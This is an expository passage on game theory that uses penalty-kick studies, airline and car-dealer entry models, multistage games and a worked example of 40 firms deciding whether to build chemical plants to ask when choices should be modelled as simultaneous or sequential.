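Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, argues that a penalty kicker and goalkeeper must move simultaneously because the ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and dive. If this is right, a kicker who randomises properly should score equally often on each side, and his choices should not depend on earlier kicks. Palacios-Huerta tested this with 1,417 penalties taken between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Buzzacchi and Pedrini (2014), in *Does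 player specialization predict player actions?*, report that Palacios-Huerta could study 42 kickers and goalkeepers individually, each involved in at least 30 penalties, and could reject equal success rates at the 5 per cent level for only three of them. The players' choices also looked random from one kick to the next, which laboratory participants rarely manage.

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, used 459 penalty kicks from the French and Italian leagues, too few to test most players individually. They therefore derived predictions that hold for a mixture of players with different abilities. One prediction, confirmed in their data, is that kickers aim at their weaker side less often than goalkeepers dive there. *Game Plan* (2020) later applied Palacios-Huerta's two-by-two model to 12,399 kicks.

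Equal success rates test the equilibrium more directly than they test simultaneity. Palacios-Huerta's counts allow a more direct check of simultaneity. If goalkeepers could see where the ball was going, they would choose the kicker's corner more often than they would if the two players chose independently.

| Kicker | Both chose the same corner | Expected if the choices are independent |
|---|---|---|
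| Left-footed (406 kicks) | 46% | 46% |
| Right-footed (1,011 kicks) | 48% | 47% |

The match is almost perfect, but it could hide reactions in both directions. A goalkeeper who waits for the kicker will pick the same side more often, and a kicker who waits for the goalkeeper will do so less often. *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025) found that both happen. Experts recorded the kicker's behaviour in 7,872 penalties, and in 20.6 per cent of them he watched the goalkeeper before picking a corner. Among the 3,997 kicks for which the goalkeeper's timing was known, the goalkeeper delayed his dive to read the kicker 38.5 per cent of the time. The paper puts the ball's flight at 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, longer than Palacios-Huerta's figure, and calls the assumption of independent choices unrealistic.

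They did not replace the simultaneous model with a sequential one. Instead they added waiting to the list of things each player can choose, and kept the choice between waiting and not waiting simultaneous. A goalkeeper who waits learns more but has less time to reach the corner. The kicker's chances of scoring show what each side can gain:

- A kick aimed at the centre in advance goes in 85 to 87 per cent of the time against an early dive, but only 27 per cent against a late one.
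- A kicker who waits for the goalkeeper scores 85 per cent of the time against an early dive and 77 per cent against a late one.

In the equilibrium of this larger game, kickers wait 21.1 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they do in practice. Goalkeepers should dive late 87.1 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as they do. Given how often kickers actually make each choice, they would score about 72 per cent of the time against a late dive, compared with 80 per cent against an early dive to their weaker side. Bransen and colleagues doubt that most goalkeepers are making a mistake. Many may be unable to dive late and still reach the ball, and the recorded success rates come from those who can. So even within a single situation with published rules, players differ in what they can see and use.

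The simple simultaneous model predicts very well how a league's kickers divide their shots between the corners. It is less useful for advising one goalkeeper against one kicker, because it omits the decision to wait, which may be the goalkeeper's most important one.

### What entry data can reveal

Economists who study market entry often observe which firms are in a market but not when they decided or what they knew. Suppose a town can support one car dealer but not two. A dealer earns 3 if alone and loses 1 if there are two. If the firms decide in sequence and the second sees the first's choice, the first enters and the second stays out. If they decide simultaneously without randomising, only one enters, but it could be either. Both models predict one dealer, so an economist can't tell which model is right from the number of dealers.

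Researchers can sometimes estimate parts of a model without settling the order of moves. In 1992 the economist Steven Berry studied which airlines served routes between large American cities, using a model in which the number of airlines on a route is the same in every equilibrium in which no airline randomises. To predict which airlines entered, he needed an order, so he estimated the model twice, once with the most profitable airlines moving first and once with the airlines already in the market moving first.

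The models' predictions differ more if simultaneous entrants randomise. Each dealer then enters with probability 3/4, so 56 per cent of towns get two dealers who both lose money and 6 per cent get none. Frequent overcrowding followed by quick exits would therefore be a sign that firms had decided without seeing each other. This evidence is weak on its own, because firms that overestimate demand can produce the same pattern, and because an economist surveying the towns ten years later would miss most of the losing dealers, who will have gone.

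### Stages, and orders left open

Many situations combine simultaneous and sequential choices. In a multistage model, agents who act in the same stage choose without seeing each other's choices, and everyone sees the results before the next stage begins. Competition between firms that publish annual plans has roughly this form, as do races with several election days.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this format with ordinary game trees, in which one player moves at each point. Either can represent the other. The tree represents a stage by the invented order of moves described earlier, and the staged model represents turn-taking by giving everyone except the current mover only one action, "do nothing". A modeller who uses stages therefore doesn't have to choose between simultaneous and sequential play for the whole situation. They choose how long a stage lasts instead,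 and a natural length is the time people need to learn what others have done and respond.

Sometimes nobody knows the order. In their 2020 work on sequential information design, Laura Doval and Jeffrey Ely characterise all the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium under some order of moves and some pattern of information. Kalai's robustness theorem, by contrast, concerns equilibria that hold under every order.

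The prisoner's dilemma in which Ben likes to repay cooperation shows how this can help. Ben can guarantee himself at least 1 by defecting, so he will never regularly cooperate while Ann defects, which would give him 0. For the same reason, Ann won't regularly cooperate while Ben defects. This is true whatever the order of moves and whatever each player sees. Mutual defection is also possible under any order, but mutual cooperation is possible only if Ben has a good chance of learning what Ann did. An observer who doesn't know the rules but sees both of them cooperate every time can therefore infer that Ben probably sees Ann's choice. However, this caution leads to weaker predictions. In the battle of the sexes, every equilibrium of the simultaneous game remains possible, including each player's favourite.

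Barberà and Gerber (2024), in *On the Endogenous Order of Play in Sequential Games*, make the order of play part of the solution. In their games of addition, any player may add an action at any point, and play ends when nobody wants to add another. They have in mind debates, agenda setting and candidate nominations, where part of the strategy is deciding when to speak. They don't allow simultaneous moves, so their method doesn't suit people who can't see each other's actions.

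In one of Barberà and Gerber's examples, any definite prediction comes entirely from the modeller's choice of who goes first. Player 2 wants something done, preferably by player 1. Player 1 would rather nobody acted, but if somebody has to, she prefers to do it herself. The worst outcome for both is that both act. If player 1 decides first, she acts, because otherwise player 2 would. If player 2 decides first, player 2 acts, because otherwise nobody would. When neither has a fixed turn, Barberà and Gerber's solution concept gives no answer.

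### Forty firms and one new market

Suppose 40 firms are each considering whether to build a chemical plant in a newly opened region. The plants will share total revenue of 105 equally, and each plant costs 10. If *n* firms enter, each makes 105/*n* − 10, so each gains 0.5 if ten enter and loses about 0.5 if eleven enter. Competition law forbids the firms from agreeing on who enters.

Dewit and Leahy (2006) cite Pankaj Ghemawat's finding that a typical titanium dioxide plant starts up at least four years after the decision to build it. A firm that waited for its rivals' plants to open would learn about them too late, but it may learn sooner from planning applications or building work, perhaps six months after the decision. Firms that decide within six months of each other are therefore choosing simultaneously for practical purposes.

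A half-built chemical plant is hard to put to any other use, so the decision to build is nearly irreversible. An announcement is easier to reverse, so rivals should give it little weight until construction starts. Dewit and Leahy point out that a firm may be able to commit to when it will invest before it can credibly commit to how much, and that Hamilton and Slutsky's game with observable delay is then the better description.

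Building work is hard to hide, so leaks matter mainly in the first six months. An analyst following 39 rivals may well misjudge one or two, but this matters little because a firm needs only a rough count of the entrants.

Whether there is a deadline could determine which model to use. If a tax concession is available only to firms that commit within the next six months, all the decisions fall into a single period and the simultaneous model applies. Without a deadline, firms can wait and see, so the modeller needs at least two stages.

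The models give similar numbers of entrants but different risks.

| Model | Number of entrants | Chance of more than ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sequential | Exactly 10 | 0% |
| Simultaneous, each firm randomises | 10.5 on average | 49% |
| Two stages, after seven firms enter in the first | 9.8 on average | 31% |

In the fully sequential model, the first ten firms in line enter and the other 30 stay out. The simultaneous game also has equilibria in which exactly ten firms enter, one for each of the 848 million possible groups of ten, but the firms have no way to settle on one of them. It is more reasonable to expect the equilibrium in which every firm enters with the same probability, about 26 per cent. The number of entrants is then between eight and 13 about 72 per cent of the time, and all the entrants lose money about half the time.

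In the two-stage version, suppose seven firms enter in the first six months and the other 33 see this before deciding. Each of the 33 then enters with a probability of about 8.5 per cent and expects to break even, while the first seven make an average profit of about 1 each. Entering early is more profitable than waiting when only seven firms do it, so more firms will want to enter early, until the risk of overcrowding in the first stage cancels the advantage. Many firms therefore still commit before they can see each other, even though they could wait, as in Matsumura's result for firms choosing quantities.

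The number of candidates matters only relative to the size of the market. With 400 candidates and ten times as many customers, the simultaneous model would predict an average of 105 entrants, with a standard deviation of 9, or 8 per cent of the average. With 40 candidates in the original region, the standard deviation is 2.8, or 26 per cent of the average. The larger market therefore comes much closer to passing Kalai's ex-post test. But with 400 candidates in the original region, the average would be 10.5 and the standard deviation 3.2, so a firm would have just as much reason as before to find out what the others had decided.
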